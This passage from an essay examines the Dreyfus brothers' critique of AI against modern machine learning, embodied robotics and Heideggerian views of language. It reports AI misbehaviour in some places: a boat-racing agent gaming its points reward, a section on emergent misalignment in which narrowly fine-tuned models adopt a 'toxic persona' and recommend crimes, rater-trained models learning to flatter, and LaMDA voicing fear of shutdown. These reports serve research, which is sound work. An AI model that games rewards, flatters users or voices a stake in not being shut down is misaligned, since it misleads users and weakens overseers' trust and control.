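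AlphaZero overcame both obstacles in chess. Nearly every serious game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and the network still estimates well who is winning. It uses the same weights for all positions instead of keeping a record for each combination of features, so what it learns from one position changes how it evaluates others. Dreyfus had suggested that accurate generalisation might not be essential in backgammon, but this is hard to believe of chess, where one careless move can lose the game.

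Dreyfus's better point was that a programmer usually has to invent the reward. A game's rules determine who won, but in most human affairs no rule specifies how good each action is. He thought people don't need such a rule because they sense directly, through their needs and emotions, how things are going. A programmer's rule can go wrong in much the same way as a set of photographs. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The program circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It kept crashing and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

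### Narrow training with broad effects

Since 2025, researchers have also found language models generalising much further than anyone intended. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave alarming answers to some questions unrelated to code, for example that humans should be enslaved. Betley called the effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security course.

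*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect. Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found a pattern of activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it improved the retrained ones. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the effect from a model trained on insecure code.

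The persona seems to exist before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small group of such patterns from a model's activity during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and that adding them to a model without the narrow training raised its rate to as much as 45 percent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a retrained model's answers from the activity the questions had produced in the original model.

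These networks evidently treat hidden security holes and bank robbery as the same kind of thing, roughly what a bad character would do. The brothers would not have expected this, because they feared that a network without a human upbringing would sort things by features that mean nothing to us. This category is a human one, and the security-course result shows that it depends on the apparent purpose of the code. The models generalise from it in a less human way, since a programmer who writes careless code doesn't normally start recommending crimes.

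The effect is less reliable than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then gave 12 open models the same training on insecure code. They tested each model with the openings of 240 sentences and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Given the words "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model's secure copy wrote about ending the friendship, and its insecure copy wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. But only 2 of the 12 models, both very large, showed the effect consistently. On average the models had acquired 93 percent of the coding skill before their other behaviour changed, so stopping the training early usually prevented the effect. Harmful advice produces the effect in smaller models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment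 with Persona Features*, trained four models on harmful medical, legal and security advice, and all four gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 percent of test questions.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list explanations based on a persona, on the intent implied by the training data, and on the training process itself, and point out that nobody can test these against each other while every team uses different models and data. They ran 8 models through 13 kinds of narrow training and found that models with the same overall rate of bad answers could misbehave in quite different ways. The important fact for the brothers' argument is that the people who chose the training examples did not foresee which type the network would assign them to.

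### What human writing and ratings supply

A defender of machine learning can reply to the Dreyfus brothers that a network can get our sense of similarity from our writing, without sharing our brains or our lives. Millions of writers use the word "hammer" for claw hammers and sledgehammers but not for bottles, and they treat some excuses as alike and others as different. A network can't predict what they will write without picking up many of these distinctions.

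Vetter and colleagues' findings partly support the reply. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the patterns behind misaligned answers, and found stories about villains and domination, so the category probably came from human writing. But further training on those documents didn't reliably make the models misbehave, while training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. Human writing therefore doesn't seem to determine when a network applies the category.

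A network can learn what people want more directly from ratings. To train GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 people to compare its answers and trained a second network to predict their choices. In 2022 it reported that this network agreed with the raters in its training data about 72 percent of the time and with new raters about 70 percent of the time. The raters agreed with one another only slightly more often, about 73 percent of the time, so the network had learned something they had in common.

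Dreyfus replied that the intelligence still comes from the people who supply the examples. That is true, but children also get much of their sense of similarity from other people. He needed to show that a network can apply what it has learned from people only to cases very like its examples, and that is an empirical claim. Larger image networks have come to rely less on texture and more on shape, and language models do well at many tasks on questions written after their training. The Dreyfus brothers were right that examples never determine a rule and that a sense of similarity has to come from somewhere. But they were wrong that only the designer or a humanlike life could provide it, since a preference for simple rules and a great deal of human writing provide much of it.

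The reply is weakest for situations that people haven't yet sorted, as in Dreyfus's example of the oil crisis. Human writing contains no agreed view of a situation that has only just arisen, so a network has to extend old categories to it, and may do so by a shortcut. The same difficulty arises with ratings, since people can rate only a small fraction of possible answers and the network has to generalise to the rest. The network also learns the raters' weaknesses along with their judgment. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Networks trained on their ratings sometimes do too, and training a language model to score well with such a network can teach it to flatter.

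## Bodies and robots that learn

The Dreyfus brothers thought that a network would need a humanlike body, among other things, to generalise as people do. Philosophers who say that intelligence depends on a body often mean different things by it, and a robot could satisfy some of them without satisfying others. They make three main demands:

- Live loop: the system must have some body, so that what it senses from moment to moment depends on what it has just done. Brooks demanded this in the 1980s, and Haugeland later argued for a strong version of it.
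- Humanlike body: the body must resemble ours in its shape, senses and ways of moving. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Alva Noë ask this of anything that is to perceive as people do.
- Bodily needs: the body must be able to go hungry, tire or get hurt. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, who founded the "enactive" approach to the mind, hold that minds grow out of the way living things keep themselves alive.

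Dreyfus made all three demands in 2007. Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, contrasts two views of what the body contributes. On one view, the body helps to build a larger system of brain, limbs and tools, and a different body could do the same job. On the other, the details of the human body are part of what makes some of our mental states what they are. Clark reports Ned Block's suspicion that many supporters of embodiment show that the body affects a mental state and then conclude that it is part of that state.

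### Best grip

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Merleau-Ponty observed that each picture in a gallery has a distance from which it is best seen. A visitor loses the whole if she stands too close and the detail if she stands too far away. She moves until the picture looks right, usually without thinking about it. Merleau-Ponty thought the body is always making adjustments like this. Being in the wrong place feels like a tension, and moving relieves it.

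Dreyfus used the tendency towards a maximal, or best, grip to explain how skilled action can have a direction without a plan. Someone carrying a heavy box shifts her hands until the weight feels balanced, and she needn't know beforehand where they will end up. Dreyfus compared this to a soap bubble, which becomes a sphere because each bit of soap responds to the forces next to it, without any information about spheres.

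The best grip depends on the body. A child and a tall adult will stand at different distances from the same picture. A robot with a suction cup for a hand will hold a parcel best wherever the cup makes a good seal. Merleau-Ponty's idea strongly supports the live loop, because nothing can improve its grip unless it can move and sense the result. It supports the demand for a humanlike body only where a machine has to share our best grips, for example to use our door handles.

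### How the body's shape orders experience

The American philosopher Samuel Todes developed Merleau-Ponty's account in a 1963 doctoral thesis, which was later reissued as *Body and World* with a foreword by Dreyfus. Todes emphasises that a human body has a front and a back and has to balance in a gravitational field. People see, reach and walk mainly forwards. As a woman walks down a street, the things she has yet to deal with are ahead of her, and the things she has dealt with fall behind. Todes holds that this arrangement contributes to our experience of time passing. She can turn to face another way, but she can't choose which way is down, so balancing also acquaints her with a world that doesn't depend on her. In a review of the same title, Pepperell writes that Dreyfus saw the book as "fleshing out" Merleau-Ponty's project.

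This is a plausible account of why human experience has the order it has, but it explains less about other kinds of agent. A robot on wheels with cameras on all sides has no front in Todes's sense, but it can still cross a room and avoid the furniture.

Shapiro makes a more specific argument from vision. When we move our heads, nearer things shift more than distant ones, and we use the difference to judge distance. He regards the movement as part of seeing, as much as anything that happens in the brain, and concludes that a creature with a different body would have a different psychology of vision. The geometry is simple. If the eye moves sideways by *m*, an object straight ahead at distance *d* shifts through an angle *θ*, where

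tan *θ* = *m* ÷ *d*

Moving 10 centimetres sideways makes an object 1 metre away appear to shift by about 5.7 degrees and one 10 metres away by about 0.6 degrees. Shapiro is right that the movement helps in judging distance, but any camera that can move sideways obtains the same information. His example shows that this way of judging distance needs a live loop between moving and sensing, but not that the loop must include a human body.

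Noë and Kevin O'Regan argue that seeing consists in an implicit grasp of how our movements change what we sense. "To perceive like us, it follows, you must have a body like ours," Noë writes. Clark discusses their example of looking at a long horizontal line. If you look up from the line, its image bends in a way that depends on the eye's spherical shape. If you look along the line, the image stays the same, because one stretch of a straight line is like any other. O'Regan and Noë point out that this second regularity would hold for an eye of any shape. So even on their theory, a creature with a very different body could grasp some of what a person grasps in seeing a straight line.

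Clark doubts the theory shows that bodily skills are part of perception in general, but he finds the claim persuasive for some conscious experiences. He tentatively proposes that a body is whatever plays a certain role in a larger system. If so, a robot or perhaps a simulated figure could have a body without looking like us.

### Haugeland's road to San Jose

Haugeland wanted a loop so tight that mind, body and world would no longer be clearly separate. In *Mind embodied and embedded*, an essay from the 1990s, he calls this relationship "intimacy". He starts his argument by asking how to tell where one component of any system ends and another begins.

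He took the answer from Herbert Simon. Components are relatively self-contained and interact through interfaces, where what passes between them is simple and well defined. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, give the example of a university whose philosophers have offices all over the campus. The philosophers still form one component, because they argue over every job candidate in long meetings and emails. The dean's office receives only a short report of their decision, so it belongs to a different component.

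Simon suggested that an ant's winding path across a beach looks complicated because the beach is, while the ant may be quite simple. Haugeland replied, in a passage that *from Having Thought* (2008) reproduces, that if the ant responds continually to the details of the sand, anyone who wants to understand the path should treat ant and beach as one unit. He argued similarly that the nerves between the brain and the fingers carry a great deal of information with no simple structure, so they don't form an interface through which a rational mind sends instructions to a body.

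Haugeland then extended the argument to things outside the body. To get from Berkeley to San Jose, he says, he picks the right road, stays on it and gets off at the end. If he had memorised a map, we would count it as part of the system that finds the way. Since the road guides him as closely as the map would have, he concludes that it is part of the system too.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that arguments like this confuse being connected to something with being part of it. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher reply that Haugeland never says the road becomes part of him, but that he and the road together make up a third thing, which finds the way to San Jose. This answers the objection as stated, but they concede that a bungee jumper and his cord are also tightly coupled, and nobody thinks the cord is thinking. In their view, a coupled system is cognitive only if the whole of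 it takes responsibility for what its states mean, a condition close to Heidegger's idea of care.

Using the amount of information as the test raises another difficulty. The cable between a computer and its screen carries a huge amount, yet it is a clear interface, because we can unplug one screen and attach another. Haugeland himself says that which interactions matter depends on what we are trying to understand. We have to mention the road to explain someone's journey, but probably not to explain why he wanted to go. If so, the boundary of the mind varies with the question, which is a much weaker claim than that the boundary has no real place.

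Most of today's robots have the sort of interface that Haugeland said people lack. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose networks for robots, describes a service in which customers upload recordings from their own machines. The company adapts a network to the recordings, and the network then controls the robots from the company's servers. The network gets live feedback, since each movement changes the camera images, but it can be in a different city from the robot, and a customer can replace either.

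### What Dreyfus asked for in 2007

In his 2007 paper on Heideggerian AI, Dreyfus praised Freeman's model of the rabbit's brain, in which past experience determines what a smell means. But he concluded that even a machine built on Freeman's principles would learn to act intelligently in our world only if things were significant for it in the way they are for us. That significance depends on how we move, what we need and enjoy, what hurts us and how we grew up. A programmer would therefore have to give the machine a detailed model of a body very like ours, with motivations like ours.

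Dreyfus moves quickly from how things are significant for us to what a machine needs to act. A guide dog has a different body, different pleasures and no culture, yet it leads people safely through cities. This suggests that acting well in our world requires sensitivity to only some of what matters to us. Dreyfus could reply that a dog is still much more like us than a computer is, but he gives no reason why only a model of our whole body could supply that sensitivity. Engineers have tried to supply it with data instead.

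### How learning robots work

Most current robots that learn general skills use a vision-language-action model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a model as taking a camera image and a written instruction and producing commands for a robot. The model treats these commands as a special kind of language. Google's RT-2 (2023) did this literally, by dividing the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres backwards or forwards at a time, moving it 1 centimetre forwards is step 153, since (1 + 5) ÷ 10 × 256 ≈ 153.6. The network produced three numbers for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The robot moved, the camera took a new picture, and the process began again.

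People supply the training examples by steering a robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the images and the movements. The network learns to predict the person's next movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Developers usually start from a network already trained on text and pictures, hoping that what it learned about words will carry over, so that a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils can also pick up blue ones without new examples.

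Many newer models produce a short sequence of movements at once, up to a second's worth, and the robot carries out part of it before the network takes in another picture. Until then, the network can't correct the movements. A carpenter who feels a nail start to bend under the hammer adjusts the next stroke, whereas such a robot may finish its sequence before adjusting.

Other robots train in simulation, where a fall does no damage and thousands of copies can practise at once. But no simulator matches the physical world exactly. In 2019 OpenAI therefore varied the simulation, including the size of the objects and the friction, until a network could handle almost any version of it. The network then controlled a real robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube one-handed. It succeeded 60 percent of the time when the cube needed 15 turns and 20 percent with the hardest scrambles.

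Some agents act only in simulation. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, follows a person's instructions in three-dimensional video games. It receives the screen image and sends keyboard and mouse commands, and it can also act in game-like worlds generated by another network. If a body is whatever plays the right role in a loop of sensing and acting, as Clark suggests, the figure SIMA 2 controls is a reasonable candidate. But nothing can happen to that figure unless the game or the generating network allows it.

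A learned world model adds a prediction of what the agent's actions will do. In 2025 Meta reported a robot controlled in this way by V-JEPA 2, a network that had trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The network first turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, *s*, and a picture of the desired result into another list, *g*. A predictor *P* estimates which list would follow from a sequence of actions *a*. The system tries many sequences and chooses the one that makes

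distance between *P*(*s*, *a*) and *g*

as small as possible. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence and then plans again from the new image. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects between 65 and 80 percent of the time. This resembles the tendency towards a best grip in that the robot keeps reducing a kind of tension. The difference is that it measures the tension against a stored picture of the goal, which Dreyfus said a person doesn't need.

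An agent can also practice inside a world model. Dreamer, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to predict the results of its actions in the video game Minecraft and then trained on short sequences of its own predictions. It learned to find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without any human examples.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Working in an unfamiliar room is a fair test of whether a robot can act in our world, since people rarely have trouble making a bed in someone else's house. In September 2026 the company Figure reported a test of this kind for Helix 2.5, the network that controls its humanoid robots. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, describes the jobs as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes the robots had never entered. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the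 whole job, and 56 percent of trials succeeded.

That standard is demanding. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 94 percent of the time will finish only 54 percent of its jobs, because 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54. Few people would accept that failure rate from a cleaner. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, explains that a familiar movement can fail at once when the bed is a different height, the gap beside the wall is narrower or a duvet corner hangs in another place.

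The comparison in Figure's test is more informative than the total. The same robot, given the same examples of the tasks but no earlier training on a large collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded 9 percent of the time. Since the robot was the same, its body can't explain the difference.

π0.5, a network that Physical Intelligence released in 2025, usually controls arms with simple grippers and is therefore much further from a human shape. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested it in simulation on a range of tasks. Among those in its training data, it always took meat off a grill and put wine in a rack, and never managed to fit a square onto a peg or put cups on a holder. On tasks that were not in the training data, it succeeded 24 percent of the time. It could close a microwave, but the recorded failures include closing the lid of a laptop. Most people would see these as nearly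 the same action.

*CogACT2* (2026) reports results for several networks on a simulated test for two-armed robots. Some were trained only in tidy scenes, then tested in scenes with random changes such as clutter and different lighting. π0.5 scored 73 percent in tidy scenes and 48 percent in the changed ones. Fast-WAM, which uses a learned world model in training, fell from 78 percent to 2 percent. When its training included varied scenes, Fast-WAM scored 92 percent in both kinds of scene.

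Dreyfus would recognise the collapse, since a network that fails because the lamp has moved hasn't picked up what matters in the task. But the recovery is awkward for him, because Fast-WAM gained only more varied examples between the two results, not a better body or any needs. In *HEIR* (2026), researchers gave six networks further training and tried three of them on 20 real pick-and-place tasks. Fast-WAM succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for π0.5 and 68 percent for the best network. So learning to predict what will happen doesn't in itself make a robot either fragile or robust. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) credits such predictions with helping another robot keep track of long tasks, because they tell it what the scene should look like next.

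Robots do sometimes cope well with unfamiliar objects. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that a network called VLAct scored 82.5 percent on long tasks with objects it hadn't trained on, compared with 47.5 percent for a similar network without its robot pretraining. In the hardest version, items such as a toy chicken and a pepper replaced everything the robot had practised with. These scores give credit for each step completed, so they are higher than they would be under Figure's scoring.

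### Brooks on touch

Brooks, whose early robots had little more than a live loop between sensing and acting, has become one of the best-known sceptics about humanoid robots. In a 1997 film, he said that he likes to find something everyone in a field assumes and negate it (Fernholz, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*). His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, from September 2025, disputes the assumption that robots can learn to use their hands from video. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that humanoids will do people's manual work as well as people do within decades.

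His main evidence concerns touch. In an experiment by Roland Johansson at Umeå University, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long, although she can see well and still feels the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. A video of her hands does not record what they sense.

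Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling, where systems seem to learn from raw data, because engineers first put the data into a form that suits the task. Speech systems, for example, used methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, because people have never had a technology for recording it and playing it back.

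The argument from past successes is the weaker of the two. Image networks used to depend on built-in assumptions about pictures, but since 2020 transformers with far fewer such assumptions have matched or beaten them when given enough data. OpenAI's hand also solved the cube without touch sensors, relying instead on cameras and on sensors inside the cube. The match experiment is harder to dismiss. It gives good reason to expect that a robot without touch would be slow and clumsy, though it doesn't prove that dexterity requires touch, since the woman did light the match and might have improved with practice.

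Brooks also objects that robots usually learn a direct connection from what they are sensing now to what they should do now. He suspects that people often follow a plan for handling an object and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. He now thinks that hands may need plans, although he earlier rejected the kind of planning used in the robot Shakey.

Robot builders have mostly replied with demonstrations. Figure argues that its humanoids can learn from video of people because they see from the same height and move in similar ways. When the home tests came out, its chief executive, Adcock (2026), called working in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics. The tests count against Brooks's claim that current demonstrations don't generalise well, but they don't address his claim about touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had explained that folding towels suits such robots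 because they can see the state of their grip and errors of a centimetre or more don't matter. Holson's challenges for humanoids include cleaning peanut butter off their hands. Figure seems to have already agreed with part of the point about touch, since about two weeks after Brooks's article it announced a robot with fingertip sensors that it said could detect a weight of three grams.

Other builders are working on the same weakness. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, lists fine dexterity among the aims of Google DeepMind's newest robot models. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that Physical Intelligence agreed that "Real-world robotic applications are not easy" while it was discussing an investment that would value it at about $20 billion. Brooks also has a commercial interest. His company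 makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids will soon take over most jobs.

The most recent results are less favourable to him. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that rates robot systems, tracks five tests of robot control. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least four times in five rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in the three months to November 2026. Performance on tasks that need precision had shown no measurable progress for a year, then improved sharply in the same three months. Robots are still slow, and most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

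### Models with no body

This jump came from systems that were not designed for robots. Playground ranks two general-purpose language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above every network built specifically to control a robot.

| System | Live loop | Humanlike body | Bodily needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 in a humanoid | Yes | Roughly, in shape | No |
| π0.5 on robot arms | Yes, with short gaps | No | No |
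| SIMA 2 in a game | Yes, inside the game | Only on the screen | No |
| Language model controlling a robot | While it has control | Depends on the robot | No |
| Language model writing software | With a computer | No | No |

A language model that controls a robot has a body of sorts for as long as the job lasts. It receives images that depend on its last command, and it couldn't pick anything up without this live loop. Its success counts against the claim that an agent can acquire physical skills only by living in such a loop, but not against the weaker claim that an agent needs the loop to use them. These models got most of their abilities from text, pictures and computer code that people had produced. Their training may have included some recordings of robots, but they rank above networks that had trained on robots far more intensively.

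The case for the live loop is weaker for tasks that aren't physical. The chess transformer that plays at grandmaster strength without searching ahead never senses the result of anything it does during training, and a language model can solve a mathematical problem in one uninterrupted answer. Neither has a body. These cases refute the claim that every kind of intelligent performance requires a live loop.

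A defender can weaken the condition to require only a loop of interaction with the surroundings, not a body. A model that works on a program for ten hours runs it, receives an error message, changes a file and runs it again. What it receives depends on what it has done, so it is in such a loop, though it has no limbs and its surroundings are a computer. Haugeland might well have allowed this, since his argument is about close interaction and does not depend on having a biological body. Long tasks do seem to go much better with such a loop than without one. But the loop is an ordinary engineering requirement that most cognitivists would accept, and even Shakey had a slow one.

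Another defence is that the models learn indirectly from human bodily experience, because the people who wrote their training texts drew on it. Harry Collins has used the case of a person with very little bodily experience to argue that language can convey much of what people learn through their bodies. Accepting this defence means giving up the claim that each agent needs a body of its own.

The demand for a humanlike body is somewhat more defensible as practical advice. Figure's robots could use recordings of people partly because they are built like people, and buildings and tools suit that shape. But a network can learn to allow for a difference in shape. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that π0.7, a successor to π0.5, folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller arms. It had used the industrial arms for other tasks, so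 it was combining a skill learned on one body with experience of another. The skill should not have transferred if it had consisted in the details of the first body, as the strong form of Shapiro's view would suggest.

None of this refutes Noë, whose claim was about perceiving *like us*. A robot that folds a shirt with two steel arms and a distant server may have no experience of the shirt, or one quite unlike ours. Nor does it show that understanding is possible without bodily needs. Every system in the table lacks such needs, so the successes show only that a machine can fold towels and play video games without them.

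## Language as a way into a shared world

Heidegger's account of the world suggests another reason why language models can learn so much from text, besides the bodily experience reflected in what people write. He thought people share a world before any of them has a private view of it, and that their language carries much of this world. Someone might learn a good deal of it by reading. But a system could store a record of how people live without taking part in that life.

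### What one does

An apprentice carpenter learns that one holds a hammer near the end of the handle, and that one doesn't borrow another person's chisels without asking. No particular person made these rules. Heidegger calls their source *das Man*, translated as "the they" or "the one". He writes in *Being and Time* that we enjoy ourselves as one enjoys oneself, judge books as one judges them, and even keep away from the crowd as one does. He thinks the one is a permanent part of human existence, but also that people hide behind it, since nobody has to answer for doing what one does. Dreyfus emphasised its useful side, arguing that without shared norms nothing would make sense to anybody. The philosopher Frederick Olafson objected that Heidegger was describing a distortion of life with other people, not its foundation.

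Dreyfus gives the example of how far apart people stand when they talk, which varies between cultures and which children pick up without being taught. A language model can learn this distance only as a fact that anthropologists have measured and reported. But writing is itself something people do together. A model learns to word a letter of condolence by adjusting to many examples, much as the apprentice learns to hammer, and then it writes such letters. The distinction between taking part in a practice and recording it is therefore much less clear for writing. However, the apprentice minds when others correct her, and it is doubtful that anything matters to a model in this way.

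*Artificial Intelligence and Understanding* draws on Heidegger's later view of language to compare language models with his idea of "the one" and with Dreyfus's idea of the background. Heidegger later wrote that "language speaks", meaning roughly that people find themselves within a language and respond to it, rather than using it to express thoughts they have already formed. On this view, it is less surprising that a system could learn so much from language alone, though Heidegger still held that only mortals respond to language in this way.

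### Idle talk

Heidegger's term for talk that has lost touch with its subject is *Gerede*, usually translated as "idle talk". When a carpenter says that a hammer is too heavy, her workmate looks at the hammer and passes her another. In idle talk, by contrast, people understand what is said and repeat it without getting any closer to what it is about. The claim gains authority from repetition: "Things are so because one says so." Heidegger says that idle talk spreads to writing too, and that the average reader can't tell which claims a writer worked out from the subject itself and which are gossip. He says he doesn't mean the term as an insult. Everyone grows up with idle talk, and genuine understanding has to develop from it and against it.

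The description fits a language model well in some ways. The model learned from what people have said, and it can talk about almost anything without having dealt with it. The philosophers Christoph Durt and Thomas Fuchs and the cognitive scientist Tom Froese make a similar comparison in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*. They discuss LaMDA, a Google model that told an engineer it had "a very deep fear" of being turned off. The engineer concluded that it was sentient. The three reply that a computer afraid of being shut down is an old cliché, best known from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People often fail to notice clichés because they repeat so many themselves.

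However, the comparison with idle talk fails in at least three ways. For Heidegger, only a being that already has a world can fall into idle talk. Someone who repeats that a mushroom is poisonous has picked and eaten other mushrooms and could go and look at this one. She has lost contact with what she is talking about, but a model trained only on text never had that contact.

The training data also contains much besides idle talk, including repair manuals and laboratory reports. Heidegger would say that these turn into idle talk as people repeat them. That is often true of opinions, but a mechanic can still fix an engine by following a copied manual.

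Heidegger thinks idle talk discourages inquiry because people assume they already understand. But a model can check its words against what they are about, at least in software, as when it revises its explanation of a program after an error message. The concept of idle talk therefore describes some of what models write, but it gives no reason to expect them to fail where what people repeat is true.

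### Madeleine

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, thinks language can teach far more about a practice than Dreyfus allowed. His dispute with Dreyfus began with a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985 and called Madeleine. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had hardly ever used her hands. People had read to her all her life, and she spoke fluently about the world. Doug Lenat, who was trying to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts, argued against Dreyfus that if she could become intelligent without a working body, so could a computer. Collins sided with Lenat, but attributed her intelligence to years of conversation rather than a store of facts.

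Dreyfus replied that Madeleine had physical and emotional feelings, that her body had an inside and an outside, and that people moved her from place to place, so she could to some extent imagine how others dealt with things. Sacks's account supports him. Sensation in her hands was normal, and when she was 60 the nurses began leaving her food slightly out of reach, until one day she reached for a bagel. Within a year she was making sculptures. The philosopher Evan Selinger also argued that even a severely disabled person has senses, a front and a back, and a feeling of up and down. *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007) is a four-part exchange in which Selinger welcomed Collins's evidence about learning through language. Dreyfus allowed that both had a point but held that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

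Collins says that Madeleine had interactional expertise, which *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* defines as the ability to talk expertly about a skill without being able to practise it. The language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but an individual can learn it without such a body. Collins's best argument comes from the division of labour in gravitational-wave physics. Each specialist can do perhaps one of the field's practical jobs, yet they all coordinate their work, so they must understand the other jobs mainly through talk. In 2006 Collins tested himself by answering a physicist's questions about the field. Nine researchers compared his answers with those of a real specialist. Seven couldn't tell them apart, and two thought that Collins was the specialist. According to Collins, Dreyfus had to maintain that nobody could coach a sport well without having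 played it at the highest level, which is hard to believe.

But Collins later decided he had agreed with Lenat too quickly. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) points out that cats, dogs and chimpanzees grow up among people and never learn to converse. He thinks they lack the right kind of brain, which human ancestors evolved along with their bodies and speech. Madeleine inherited that kind of brain and computers don't, so her case doesn't show that a computer could learn as she did. Collins adds that if engineers built something like a human brain, it could learn a society's ways through conversation alone. He leaves open whether it would also need senses like Madeleine's.

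Language models are a better test than Madeleine, because a model trained on text has neither her inheritance nor her senses. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people talked for five minutes with a person and a model, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, they chose it 73 percent of the time. These five-minute conversations were much less demanding than the ones Collins had in mind, but the result shows that fluent conversation doesn't require a body or an evolved brain. Dreyfus's remaining claim about full understanding therefore needs support from something other than how a speaker talks.

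### Collins on language models

Collins regards neural networks as a great advance, since they learn from a society's language much as people do, but he doesn't think these models vindicate him. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) argues that learning from the internet isn't the same as socialisation. Children learn to speak from a few trusted people who call a rattle a rattle every time. Collins speculates that this gives them their sense that the world is stable and that statements can be true. At school they learn to write, and later they join specialist groups. A language model starts partway through this sequence, with writing by everyone at once. Collins adds that a baby miraculously born able to read, and given only the internet, would form no stable world either, even though it was conscious.

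His later work concerns the other end of the sequence, where experts make new knowledge. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how gravitational-wave physicists reacted to a paper that attacked their main method. The paper looked professional, but the physicists decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style struck them as wrong. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgments mostly by talking within small groups, and that language models have access only to what people eventually write down.

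Collins and Thorne tested the idea with the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. The contestant picks A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens C and shows a goat. The chance that the car is in A is still 1/3, so the chance that it is in B is 2/3, and the contestant should switch. In April 2025 they asked 20 models whether a contestant should switch if the players were survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 said yes. The ten people whose answers they counted all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which she could milk or eat. She would then do better to keep A, since the chance of a goat is 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. One person noticed that she might take the goat in C.

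The contrast is striking, but the comparison somewhat favoured the people. The researchers had just explained the original puzzle to them, which made the apocalypse stand out as the new element. The researchers also discarded two of the people's replies for giving no reason, and either might have come from someone who ignored the goats' value, as the models did.

Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the puzzle once people have discussed it online, and they credit the improvement to human writing rather than better reasoning. They cite a version with glass doors, which ChatGPT failed in 2023 and later solved. But Collins also tried a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered it perfectly, although it is unlikely that anyone had written about it, and he and Thorne admit they can't explain this. A fairer test would use new variations each year, given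 to models before they are published. If Collins and Thorne are right, scores on this test shouldn't rise.

Collins and Thorne go too far when they say that models fail as soon as a question has no discussion in the written record. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best published method for this case, from 1969. Collins and Thorne do allow that computers can contribute to "hypernormal" sciences, where everyone agrees on what counts as a solution. The defensible part of their claim is therefore that models are at a disadvantage where experts are still discussing a question and haven't yet agreed. Even this is mainly a problem of access, since they think a model that could join those conversations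 in a structured way might learn from them. Collins still holds that language can be enough if it comes from the right people in the right order.

### Patterns of language use

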